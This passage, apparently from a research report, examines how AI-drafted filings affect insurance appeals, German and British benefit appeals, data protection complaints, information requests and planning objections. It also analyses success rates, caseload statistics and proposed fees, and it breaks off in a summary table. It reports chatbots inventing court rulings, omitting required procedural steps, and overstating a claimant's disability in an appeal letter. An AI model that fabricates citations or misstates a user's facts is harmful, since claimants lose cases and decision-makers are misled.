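GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) gives the lower Counterforce figure, and the podcast ShiftShapers gives the higher one. Shah has since told the HealthWell Foundation (2026) that "up to 75%" of all appeals succeed. If that is the right comparison, people who use his tool do no better than others who appeal.

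Claimable's founder, Warris Bokhari, put the success rate of its appeals at 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. IBTimes UK's *Claimable* reports a rate of over 85% for an early group of several hundred appeals, and TIME (2026) reports 80%, with more than $30 million recovered for patients. Claimable's launch announcement described an 80% rate in its pilot as 1.6 times the average, which implies an average of 50%. That comparison would be very different if another average were used.

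| Comparison group | Share of appeals that succeed | How 80% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for older people | Over 80% | No better |
| Claimable's implied average | 50% | 1.6 times as high |
| HealthCare.gov plans in 2024 | 34% | 2.4 times as high |

A fair comparison group would be people who appeal similar insurers' denials without AI, where the type of denial, the treatment and the stage of appeal are the same. Even then, people who seek out an appeal tool may have stronger cases or more helpful doctors. A trial could avoid this selection effect by randomly giving some patients an AI-drafted letter and others a good template.

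Researchers would also have to follow up every patient, because insurers send their decisions to the patient and the maker of a tool may never learn how an appeal ended. Suppose 1,000 people download a letter, 400 report back and 300 of them won. The maker can advertise a 75% success rate, but if the other 600 lost or never sent the letter, only 30% of the people who downloaded it won.

Joani Reisen's case comes closer to a comparison, because she had already lost two appeals without the AI tool Counterforce. Her insurer had stopped covering Concerta, which she had taken for ADHD for more than a decade, and rejected both appeals despite her doctors' support. She then won with Counterforce, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). The new letter may have persuaded the insurer, but a third attempt, new evidence or a copy to the regulator could also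 have done so.

AI drafting tools could help many patients by leading more people to appeal, even if the success rate stayed the same. In 2024, patients with HealthCare.gov plans won about 89,000 appeals. If twice as many people appealed and succeeded equally often, insurers would reverse another 89,000 denials. The additional appeals might be weaker, and the 2024 figures can't show whether they would be, because Claimable and Fight Health Insurance only launched that year.

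### When the insurer uses AI too

Insurers increasingly use AI to review claims and requests for approval. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and Djiberou Mahamadou (2026) write that AI could help approve straightforward requests faster and support appeals, but warn that it can also reinforce past patterns of unjust denial. Patients' appeals are one of the few checks on such patterns, so the danger is greatest where patients rarely appeal.

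A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns its use of an algorithm, nH Predict, in connection with Medicare Advantage patients' care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the allegation, even if true, does not show that 90% of all the denials were wrong. It would still be a serious failing, because an insurer that refuses 1,000 claims and receives ten appeals can reverse nine and keep the savings on the other 991. If appeals took less time and money, that practice would be less profitable, whether or not AI improved the letters.

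Some states have passed laws to ensure that a person takes part when an insurer denies a claim, according to KFF, but Congress has passed no law specifically on AI. Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people, is testing AI in prior authorisation decisions for some services.

### Medical records in a chatbot

People drafting a complaint or an appeal may paste medical records into a chatbot. The ombudsman warns that AI companies may train their systems on what users enter, and may process it in other countries. It advises people to leave out their full name and NHS number, use placeholders such as "[the nurse]", and add the real details on the complaint form. In the United States, HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but it generally doesn't cover what a patient types into a consumer chatbot.

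Removing the name from a record does not make it anonymous, because a rare diagnosis, a hospital and the date of an operation may be enough to identify the patient. A full record can also reveal a past pregnancy or a psychiatric illness unrelated to the dispute.

A complaint about a fall requires little personal information, because the daughter can describe the night in a few lines without uploading any notes. An insurance appeal requires more, including the diagnosis, test results and treatment history. The patient can still limit what she shares by selecting only the pages relevant to the insurer's conditions and adding her name, address and policy number after the letter is finished. The charity Triage Cancer offers a version of the Counterforce tool and promises, in *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*, to keep personal information confidential. Users should still find out how long a service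 keeps their documents and whether it trains models on them.

Someone who complains on a relative's behalf is sharing that person's private information. The ombudsman may check that the patient has agreed to the complaint, but nobody checks that the patient has agreed before, for example, a daughter pastes her father's medical notes into a chatbot, so she should ask him first.

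## Appeals over welfare benefits

People appealing against a benefit decision, like patients appealing against an insurer's refusal of treatment, have to show that they meet fixed conditions. In benefit appeals, though, the judge helps look for missing evidence. Urgent applications to Germany's social courts, which hear these disputes, rose by about half in 2025, and judges think chatbots are part of the reason. Nobody has shown that AI drafting makes a benefit appeal more likely to succeed.

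### How a benefit appeal runs

A German jobcentre, the office that pays basic income support, may decide that a claimant's rent is too high and cover only part of it. To challenge this, the claimant first sends the jobcentre an objection, normally within a month, and the jobcentre reviews its decision. If it doesn't change the decision, the claimant can sue in a social court without paying a court fee or hiring a lawyer. The senior judge Jens Blüggel explains in Landessozialgericht NRW's *NRWs höchster Sozialrichter aus Detmold fordert verständlichere Gesetze* that the court must establish the facts itself. In a medical dispute, it can question the claimant's doctors or commission an expert report.

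An ordinary claim at the court in Duisburg took 13.65 months on average in 2025, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Someone who cannot wait that long can make an urgent application for a provisional order, which took 1.65 months. To uphold an ordinary claim, the judge must be almost certain that the claimant is entitled to the money. For an urgent order, entitlement need only be more likely than not, but the claimant must also show why the matter cannot wait.

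The British system is similar. In England and Wales, a person who is refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with long-term health conditions or disabilities, must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider. They can then appeal to an independent tribunal for free. The panel, usually a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability, asks about the person's daily life.

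In both countries, most cases depend on facts about daily life or income. The woman with the rent dispute needs her lease, her bank statements and perhaps proof that she looked for a cheaper flat.

### What the 55% figure counts

Schmitz and colleagues write that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. They cite an April 2026 report in the legal news service Legal Tribune Online. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the German judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, cites the same report but gives 55% as the rise in urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia.

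Official figures support the narrower version. The table combines two Justiz NRW series, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) and *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The series on urgent applications ends in 2024, so the table's last figure for them is the 2024 figure plus 55%.

| New cases in North Rhine-Westphalia | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025 |
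|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 80,052 | 89,384 | 60,671 | 66,308 | +9% |
| Urgent applications | 8,569 | 7,431 | 4,888 | about 7,600 | +55% |
| Total | 88,621 | 96,815 | 65,559 | about 73,900 | +13% |

The total caseload therefore rose by about 13%, and ordinary claims made up two thirds of the increase. Even after the surge, the courts received fewer cases of each kind than in 2016.

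The national pattern for 2025 looks much the same. Ordinary claims rose by 10% and urgent cases by 47%, according to a survey by a German judges' journal reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026).

Growth has been faster in 2026, at least in disputes with jobcentres. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures for January to July from two claimants' organisations and a lawyers' association. Compared with the same months of 2025, objections rose by 31%, court claims by about 19% and urgent cases by 125%. Urgent cases rose in all 16 states and more than doubled in 12.

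### How much chatbots explain

The Duisburg court received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705. Most of the rise came in the second half of the year, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. The court says these applicants increasingly use free chatbots because they face a language barrier or cannot find a specialist lawyer. Germany has only 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law, according to a Bundestag paper (2026).

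Nobody has counted the AI-drafted applications. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label them, so the court relies on its judges' impressions. The judges believe AI helped write a considerable share of the papers in basic income cases, especially where people have no lawyer, but plays a smaller part in pension cases. The federal government told parliament in May 2026 that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-drafted filings.

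In Duisburg, urgent applications in basic income disputes rose by 45%, from 503 to 728, while ordinary claims rose by 1%, from 2,530 to 2,555. If chatbots only made writing easier, ordinary claims should have risen markedly too. Chatbots may be steering people towards the urgent route. The judges' association has seen them recommend an urgent application to people who had not yet applied to the jobcentre for the benefit. But real hardship would produce the same pattern, because someone about to lose their flat cannot wait a year for a decision on an ordinary claim.

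Some of the growth has causes unrelated to AI. Duisburg had many disputes, mostly urgent, over assistants for children in nurseries after the regional authority changed how it approves them. Its health insurance cases rose by 9%, but that category consists mainly of billing disputes between hospitals and insurers. In Hesse, where cases rose by almost 20% in 2025, the Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) points to the weak economy, the cost of living and an increase in benefit claims.

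Benefit rules have changed too. Articles in the newspaper taz describe tougher rules under the 2026 replacement for Bürgergeld, the basic income benefit. Helena Steinhaus of Sanktionsfrei, a group that supports claimants, says jobcentres now make much harsher decisions. Stricter rules could explain some of this year's growth, but not a surge that began in mid-2025.

Chatbots probably caused much of the sudden rise in urgent applications, given its timing and the number of applicants without lawyers. The evidence that they raised the number of ordinary claims is much weaker.

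### What reaches the judge

Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions of more than 4,000 pages. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reports a maximum of 300 pages in Saxony. Walsroder Zeitung says applications now often run to 20 pages or more, which is probably closer to what judges normally see. Judges in Duisburg regularly find invented rulings and laws in AI-drafted submissions.

Bad procedural advice can hurt the claimant more than the length. For example, a person must properly register as unemployed before she can receive unemployment benefit. The judges' association says that chatbots asked to draft an urgent application often fail to mention this. The application then fails, and she may lose money for every week she has not registered.

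Judges also see claimants ignore requests for documents because they let a chatbot run their case. Suppose the judge in the rent dispute asks for three months of bank statements. The claimant pastes the letter into a chatbot and sends back a six-page argument about human dignity instead of the statements. The judge still can't tell whether the claimant has other income, although the statements might have settled the case in her favour.

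Urgent cases go first, so a surge in them can delay other cases. The president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview that urgent cases could block the courts (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). That had not happened at the Duisburg court by the end of 2025. Its judges issued 387 decisions in urgent cases, up from 246, despite having the equivalent of two fewer full-time judges. The average ordinary claim still finished about a month sooner than the year before. However, the court closed 8% fewer cases overall and its backlog grew by 4%, so delays may come later.

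### Whether more claimants win

Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves claimants' chances in the social courts. The courts' published success rates do not separate AI-drafted cases from others, and the rates differ in what they count.

| Where, in 2025 | What counts as success | All claims | Basic income claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Full or partial success | 32.9% | 19.5% |
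| Duisburg | Full or partial success | 33.4% | 17.2% |
| Detmold | Full success only | 12.1% | 9.1% |

The Detmold figures come from the court's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*, and the other two rows come from the Duisburg report. Sell gives a higher national figure, with about one in three cases against jobcentres ending in at least a partial correction. In North Rhine-Westphalia, basic income claimants do worse than others, and they are the group in which judges suspect the most AI use. But their worse results may have nothing to do with AI, since their disputes are different.

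Claimants in Saxony won 26.3% of the cases that judges decided in 2022, 23.4% in 2024 and 21.2% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The decline started well before urgent cases surged. These rates leave out the 1,403 claims in 2025 in which the authority gave in before a ruling, and the 5,643 that claimants withdrew. If chatbots lead people to bring hopeless cases and drop them once the judge explains the law, those cases would not affect the success rate.

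American data on federal Social Security suits do not fill the gap, because courts in these suits only review an existing record. The data therefore reveal little about hearings where claimants describe their lives.

### The British figure of 60%

In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore writes that appeals over DWP benefits have risen by more than 60% since "the first benefit-specific AI tools appeared in 2022". He does not give the number of appeals, say when the period ends, or name the tools.

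The increase looks larger because it is measured from a low starting point. The DWP suspended many assessments during the pandemic, which reduced the number of decisions people could appeal against, and the tribunal was still receiving fewer appeals in 2022 than before the pandemic. The tribunal has also received far more appeals without any help from AI. There were more than 500,000 in 2012–13, before the government made people ask for a reconsideration first.

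A 60% rise in appeals could also have several causes. The number of appeals equals the number of benefit decisions, times the share that go against the claimant, times the share of those that people appeal. In this invented example, appeals rise by 60% in two ways.

| | Decisions | Share against the claimant | Share of those appealed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 40% | 10% | 40,000 |
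| More people claim | 1,600,000 | 40% | 10% | 64,000 |
| More people appeal | 1,000,000 | 40% | 16% | 64,000 |

Help with writing appeals would mainly produce the pattern in the last row. Claims for disability benefits have grown a lot since the pandemic, so at least some of the British increase belongs in the row above it. Stricter assessments would have the same effect by raising the share of decisions that go against claimants. The 60% figure is not evidence about AI until someone separates these factors.

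Claimants have won well over half of the Personal Independence Payment (PIP) appeals that tribunals have decided in recent years. Many people who appeal therefore have a good case, whatever prompted the appeal.

### An appeal about difficulty walking

Suppose a man with a damaged hip applies for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) in England. One part of the assessment awards points based on how far he can walk.

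| Distance he can manage | Points |
|---|---|
| More than 200 metres | 0 |
| More than 50 and up to 200 metres | 4 |
| More than 20 and up to 50 metres | 8, or 10 if he needs an aid such as a stick |
| Up to 20 metres | 12 |

The claimant needs 8 points for the standard mobility payment and 12 for the higher one. A distance counts only if he can walk it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as he reasonably needs to, and in no more than twice the time a healthy person would normally take. He must also have this difficulty on more than half of the days. The DWP accepts that he has some trouble walking but thinks he can walk 150 metres, so it gives him 4 points.

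He writes one page for the tribunal, which includes these entries from the weeks before the decision.

| Date | What he tried to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Walk 40 metres from the car to the surgery | Stopped once, then sat for ten minutes before he could go to the desk |
| 9 March | Walk 120 metres to the shop | Turned back after about 45 metres; a neighbour bought his bread |
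| 13 March | Walk 150 metres to the end of the road | Managed it in nine minutes, and could not leave the house the next day |

He adds that he could not get beyond 50 metres on 19 of the 28 days he recorded (68%). The walk to the shop shows the panel his usual limit. The 150 metres he covered in the last entry should not count against him, because a healthy person would take about two minutes to walk that far and he could not do it again the next day. Admitting to a better day also makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

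The panel would learn none of this from ten pages of case law. The judge already knows what "reasonable time" means and has probably applied it that week. Even a correctly cited ruling can't show how far this man can walk. If he hands in the cases instead of the diary, the panel has to question him to get the facts, and he may not remember the dates.

A chatbot can also damage a good case by misstating the details. If the man types that walking is agony and asks for the strongest possible appeal, it might write that he "cannot walk more than 20 metres", because that matches the rule for 12 points. At the hearing, the doctor asks how he got there. He says he walked from the car park, about 80 metres away, and had to stop twice. That answer fits his diary and might have helped him, but it contradicts his letter, so the panel may start to doubt the rest of what he says.

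Exaggeration is riskier still for someone who already has an award and appeals for a higher one, because the tribunal can reduce the existing award. Dates also matter because the tribunal considers the man's condition at the time of the DWP's decision. If his hip got worse three months later, he would need to report the change or make a new claim. If a chatbot rewrites his diary as a general description in the present tense, the text no longer shows which period he means.

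### False medical certificates in Brazil

The man with the damaged hip would be exaggerating, perhaps without noticing. Schmitz and colleagues mention a more serious problem in Brazil, where some people have tried to get temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. They describe this as bad faith for personal gain, whereas most of their cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. They do not say how common these attempts are.

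A medical certificate is evidence because a doctor examined the patient and vouches for the result. A worker with a back injury can ask a chatbot to explain his doctor's certificate or write the letter that goes with it without changing the evidence. If he has the chatbot produce the certificate, he is committing fraud even if his back is injured.

False medical certificates and AI-drafted letters call for different responses. An agency can check a certificate with the doctor named on it, but AI style in a claimant's letter is not a sign of fraud. The Brazilian authorities have introduced AI tools to detect false certificates, which are a more appropriate target than the letters.

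### Valid claims that nobody used to make

More appeals may mean that more people are getting the benefits they are legally entitled to. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, points out that governments design services around an expected level of use, and that not everyone who qualifies makes a claim. Chatbots reduce the burdens that kept some of these people from claiming.

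German figures show that many benefit decisions are wrong. Sell reports that people filed about half a million objections against jobcentres in 2025, and that between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to at least a partial correction. That suggests 125,000 to 167,000 corrected decisions a year. An error or omission by the authority was the decisive reason in 51% of the successful objections. These figures cover only people who objected, and presumably some who didn't object had also received a wrong decision.

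The courts were also receiving unusually few cases before the surge. New social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026). If people had stopped suing because they could not find a lawyer, chatbots may be bringing some of them back. But fewer people may have needed to sue, and someone who files an urgent court application without ever having applied for the benefit does not have the same unmet legal need as someone who could not find a lawyer.

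A benefits agency could audit unappealed refusals to find out whether a rise in appeals is coming from people with valid claims. Suppose 400,000 refusals a year go unappealed, and independent reviewers find that 150 of a random sample of 1,000 were wrong. About 60,000 people a year would then be missing out on money they are owed. The agency could repeat the audit as appeals rose. If the number of uncorrected errors fell, the additional appeals would be coming from people with valid claims. If appeals doubled and the number of errors stayed the same, most of the additional appeals would be coming from people with weak cases.

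It would also help if courts recorded whether each claimant had a lawyer, whether she had sued before, and how the case ended, including concessions and withdrawals. They could then count how many of the additional cases got the claimant money.

### A fee for urgent applications

Germany may act before it has such data. taz reported that the state justice ministers called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a small charge (Schutzgebühr) to discourage needless ones. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for claims.

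A charge would probably reduce the number of cases, but it would fall on people who go to court saying they have too little to live on. Even €50 would be almost a tenth of the €563 a month that a single adult on basic income support receives for living costs. Some claimants with strong cases might be unable to pay, and others might borrow the money because a chatbot told them they would win. An exemption for poor people would cover most of those who make urgent applications, but they would have to fill in another form to get it.

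The judges' association proposes an online route that guides people through an urgent application or an ordinary claim. Such a form could stop some hopeless applications before they reached a judge by first asking whether the claimant had applied for the benefit and received a decision. It could also ask for the lease and bank statements straight away.

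## Data protection complaints, information requests and planning objections

Authorities must act on some filings even if they are badly written or wrong. European data protection regulators must examine complaints about how organisations use personal data. British public bodies must answer requests for information without asking why anyone wants it, and planning officers must consider objections before a council decides. Complaints and information requests have risen sharply since chatbots became common, though chatbots are not the only cause. Authorities can refuse abusive requests, but the legal tests do not depend on whether a chatbot wrote the request.

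### Data protection complaints

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to give them a copy of the data it holds about them, or to correct or delete that data. Someone who gets no proper answer can complain to a regulator for free. The regulator must examine the complaint "to the extent appropriate", so it can settle a simple matter by reminding the organisation of its duties and keep full investigations for serious cases.

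Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) says in its *Annual Report 2025* that most complaints about access to data stem from a soured relationship at work, a disagreement over money or poor customer service. British law has kept the same right of access, so the bank customer with the unauthorised payment could ask for the bank's notes on her case, which might show that nobody had investigated it.

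Regulators received far more complaints in 2025 than in 2024.

| Regulator | What it counts | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | All submissions | +60% |
| Hesse | Complaints (from 3,839 to 6,070) | +58% |
| Berlin | Complaints and enquiries | +50% |
| Ireland | All new cases, including requests for advice (16,160 in 2025) | +45% |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Complaints (from 1,628 to 2,276) | +40% |
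| Saxony | Complaints and requests for inspections | +29% |

Most of the German figures come from the state regulators: HBDI's *54. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz / 8. Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* for Hesse, BlnBDI's *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen* (2026) for Berlin, ULD (2026) for Schleswig-Holstein and SDTB for Saxony. The Hamburg figure comes from MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog received 'exploding number of complaints,' 2025 report says*.

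### What caused the rise

The Hessian report explains the increase in the most detail. A court ruling on how long credit agencies may keep data, together with press coverage, drew attention to companies based in the state. Complaints about credit agencies and debt collectors rose from 503 to 1,613. Complaints about video surveillance rose from 295 to 539, partly because cameras have become cheaper. For complaints of every kind, people learn from chatbots that they can take a privacy problem to the regulator for free, and many then have a chatbot write the complaint.

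Complaints about credit agencies and debt collectors account for half of the 2,231 additional complaints. Without these and the camera complaints, the total rose by 29%, from 3,041 to 3,918. Chatbots may explain much of this smaller rise, but it does not measure their effect, because they may also have helped people complain about credit agencies, and some of the rise may have other causes. Complaints about employers rose by 83%, while those about schools, universities and archives fell by 41%, although a chatbot can draft either kind.

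Longer advice calls to HBDI, the regulator in Hesse, also fell from 3,084 to 2,796, which could mean that some people now ask a chatbot instead. However, HBDI estimates the yearly figure from the calls it counts each November, so the drop may be due to chance.

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, considers chatbots a main reason for the rise because they make her office easier to find, according to heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*. She also mentions growing public awareness and the spread of digital services. Kamp warns that chatbots raise false expectations because their legal assessments are often incomplete or wrong.

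Chatbots do not seem to have made people much more likely to complain to the wrong regulator, at least in Schleswig-Holstein. About 19% of complaints there belonged with another authority in 2025, compared with 18% the year before.

### Why regulators want short complaints

The Irish total overstates the growth in formal complaints. Only 3,385 of the 16,160 new cases went on to formal complaint handling. That number rose 27%, but its share of new cases fell from roughly 24% in 2024 to about 21%. Chatbots could have lowered the share by producing more unsuitable complaints, but staff may also have resolved more problems at the start.

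The commission says that AI has made the documents people send more numerous and complex, and that it often leads to inaccurate or invalid requests. With or without AI, people often make the mistake of demanding that an old medical diagnosis be corrected. The right to correction covers facts, and a past diagnosis is usually an accurate record of what a doctor thought at the time. A fierce demand drafted by a chatbot will probably fail. The patient may do better by asking the hospital to attach a statement of her disagreement to the record.

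Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Irish commissioners have asked people to "submit something short and to the point". New complaints were on course to pass 20,000 in 2026. The commission finds the correspondence between the person and the organisation most useful, because it shows what the person asked for and how the organisation answered. A complaint can therefore be a few sentences with the emails attached. Koumpouras (2026) reports in *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων* that Greece's regulator finds AI useful for organising a complaint but a problem when the result is very long.

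None of these regulators has published results for AI-drafted complaints. In Hesse, formal measures such as reprimands, orders and fines rose only from 115 to 124, but this does not show how many complaints succeeded, because most organisations fix a problem once the regulator points it out. In Ireland, the commission formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases, but this does not mean that nearly all the other complaints were sound, because many ended with advice or an informal settlement.

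The strain on staff is easier to see. The Irish commission finished 2,569 complaints in 2025, about 800 fewer than it took in. The regulator in Hesse, whose staff has not grown, can no longer meet the legal deadlines for all submissions. It plans to deal first with cases where people most need protection, so others will wait longer. People can sue a regulator that leaves a complaint unanswered, but only three did so in Hesse in 2025, down from six.

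### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request recorded information from UK-wide public bodies and those in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The body must normally reply within 20 working days. A request is separate from a complaint but can provide evidence for one. The resident whose bin the council's crew missed three times could request her street's collection records.

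Freedom of information requests to UK government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025, according to three lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer. They suspect that AI contributed but do not know how many requests it helped to write. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Freedom of Information Act, says AI "may explain" the increase at many public bodies in 2025. Scotland has its own law, and its commissioner attributes unprecedented demand to several factors, according to mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026).

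Some councils have seen much slower growth. The central government figures imply an average rise of about 17% a year, but Peters reports 6% in Telford and Wrekin and 7% in the London borough of Merton, a gap that chatbots alone would not explain.

The ICO's May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, explains that AI-written requests may misstate people's rights or cite court cases and ICO decisions that do not exist. Such errors do not make a request invalid, and the public body can correct them. A false citation is therefore much less dangerous in an information request than in court, where it can lead to a fine. If a resident cites an imaginary ruling but clearly asks for her street's collection records, the council still has to deal with her request.

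The guidance does not change the law. In the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), Deborah Clark of the ICO says the guidance should help staff apply existing principles consistently, however someone created the request. Stone King's *AI-generated Freedom of Information Act requests* lists a public body's main options: asking what an unclear request means, refusing one that would cost too much or is vexatious, and correcting mistakes about the law. The body must also give the requester reasonable advice and help.

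A chatbot can hurt a requester by making her request too broad. Burges Salmon lawyer Amanda Leiu, in *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests*, describes AI-assisted requests as longer, broader and less focused than earlier ones. A council can refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would take more than 18 hours, while the limit for central government is 24 hours. A chatbot that broadens a request could push it over the limit, allowing the council to refuse a request it would otherwise have had to answer.

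| What the resident asks for | Work for the council | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collection records for her street in March | One report, 30 minutes | Within the limit |
| All emails, notes and records about missed collections since 2023 | Nine mailboxes at 3 hours each, 27 hours | The council may refuse |

Splitting the broad request into several smaller ones may not help, because the council can often add together the cost of similar requests from the same person. But the council should suggest how she could narrow her request.

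The British government is considering a lower cost limit for information requests, and Wiggin's *AI and FOI Requests* names AI drafting as one reason their cost is rising. News organisations object to the plan. A lower limit would discourage sprawling requests, but it would also let public bodies refuse precise ones whose answers are hard to find, including some from journalists. A milder remedy is clear advice, such as the Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026), which asks people to check the tone of an AI-written request and look up anything in it they do not understand.

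Private companies face a related problem, because the GDPR lets people request their own data from any organisation that holds it. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* finds that these requests have also become longer and broader. An employee in a dispute who wants only her manager's emails about her shifts will probably get them sooner if she asks for just those.

### Australia's proposed fee

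Australia charged A$30 for an information request until 2010. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to allow a new application fee, except for people seeking their own personal information. The government cited a wave of AI-generated requests as one reason. The bill needed the support of other parties in the Senate, but the conservative Coalition and the Greens both opposed it.

In August 2026 Schmitz and colleagues still described the fee as something Australia had considered. In the same paper, they list the reintroduction of fees among government responses that appear effective. Nobody had paid the Australian fee, so the proposal is not evidence that fees are effective.

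The exemption would have protected someone asking for her own benefit file, but not the resident asking for a street's bin records. A fee might stop one person from sending hundreds of requests for fun, but it would do less to stop a well-funded group and would not make any request shorter.

### How planning officers weigh objections

An English council must decide a planning application according to its development plan, unless other relevant planning matters justify a different decision. Loss of daylight, noise and road safety are relevant, but a fall in the value of a neighbour's house is not. A planning officer summarises and assesses the objections. One letter showing that lorries could not turn safely in a narrow lane can therefore matter more than 500 letters about house prices.

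Objector, a British AI service, scans a planning application for possible grounds of objection, ranks them by likely impact and drafts a letter. A neighbour worried that a new wall will darken her kitchen might benefit from learning that daylight is a relevant issue, though she would still have to supply the position of her window and its distance from the wall. But software that looks for objections will find some in almost any application, and Peters writes that people could now have AI check every planning notice within three miles of home and object to them all. The number of letters therefore becomes a worse guide to how many people a development would harm.

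Identical objections add little legal weight because they make the same point. Their number can still matter, since many councils send an application to a committee of councillors if enough people object, and councillors notice when many voters are angry. The legal test does not depend on who wrote an objection, so an AI-drafted letter should count for as much as a handwritten one that makes the same point. But an officer who finds an invented policy in the letter may doubt the rest of it. Nobody appears to have tested whether officers discount objections merely because they sound like a chatbot wrote them.

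Campaigns have already used AI on a large scale. According to Peters, one generated at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a case in Sydney, where the operators of a go-kart track asked their social media followers for support when the track's lease came under threat. With the help of AI, the followers broke the city's previous record of 800 submissions by making 3,682, almost all in favour of the operators' application.

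The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. One person could read them in about three working days at an ordinary pace, though the estimate is more plausible if it includes recording and assessing each submission. The submissions averaged only 94 words, so the burden came from their number, and a word limit would hardly have helped.

### Blocking and mass dismissal

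During a public consultation on Japan's Strategic Energy Plan, the authorities blocked some submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Schmitz and colleagues report that the authorities also dismissed responses in batches. German authorities dismissed some public comments on environmental assessments in the same way.

Blocking an IP address is quick, but a family, an office or a university may share one, so a block aimed at one prolific sender can shut out others. Someone determined to flood a consultation can also switch to another connection.

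Batch processing is easier to defend if officials answer the shared argument properly. If 10,000 people send the same letter, one careful reply loses nothing of substance. However, software may group letters that look alike but contain different facts. For example, one of the 10,000 might mention that a proposed power line crosses a flood plain. AI also makes copies harder to recognise, because a campaign can give each supporter a differently worded version of the same argument.

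RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of public participation, proposes software that groups responses by viewpoint and identifies positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters with the same message would then count as one view. This could help politicians choose between policies, but it suits planning less well, because an objection may be correct even if no other group supports it. For example, only one resident may know that a lane floods every winter.

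### Individuals, campaigns and hostile filers

A few of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected involve organised attempts to overload or misuse a service, including mass information requests and mass challenges to American voters' registrations. A wrongly upheld challenge can remove an eligible voter from the register, harming someone who had no part in the dispute.

| Who is filing | Example | What the volume shows | Suitable response |
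|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a grievance | A resident asking for her street's bin records | Nothing about the merits | Ask her to clarify or narrow the request |
| A campaign | Supporters of the Sydney go-kart track | Some public support | Group the arguments, but look for new facts |
| A hostile mass filer | Someone challenging thousands of voters without good evidence | Possibly one person's effort | Check identities and evidence; refuse where the law allows |

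Someone can also file many complaints without being hostile. A tenant might write to her council, an ombudsman and a data protection regulator because none of them has told her who is responsible. An authority that sees only a stack of AI-drafted letters could easily mistake her for a campaigner.

### When an authority may refuse

A British public body may refuse a vexatious information request. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that the ICO's guidance on these refusals focuses on the request's burden, motive and value, not on how someone produced it. A separate rule lets public bodies refuse "manifestly unreasonable" requests for environmental information, but they must also weigh the public interest in releasing it.

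Under the GDPR, an organisation may charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and a regulator may do the same with complaints. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 77 complaints a man had sent Austria's regulator in about 20 months were not excessive because of their number alone. The regulator also had to show that he intended to abuse the system.

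AI use can still matter indirectly under these tests. Suppose a council receives 300 requests from one person in an afternoon, all from the same template and with no apparent purpose. Answering them would be a heavy burden and have little value, and the pattern suggests that the sender does not want the answers. The council would have equally good grounds to refuse if he had typed them himself. By contrast, a single ten-page request from the resident with the missed bins has an obvious purpose, even if a chatbot filled it with rulings that do not exist, so the council should ask her which records she wants.

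## What the cases share, and how institutions respond

People have used chatbots in all eight channels in the table below. Researchers have estimated the effect of AI drafting on a claimant's chances for only one of these channels. In another, they have found a difference that nobody can yet explain.

| Channel | Who decides | What wins | Cost of filing | Change in volume | Known effect of AI drafting on success | Main response |
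|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer finance complaints | The company | An account that persuades staff to grant relief | Free | Quadrupled from 2023 to 2025 | Shin and colleagues estimate +6.9 points | Notices and identity checks |
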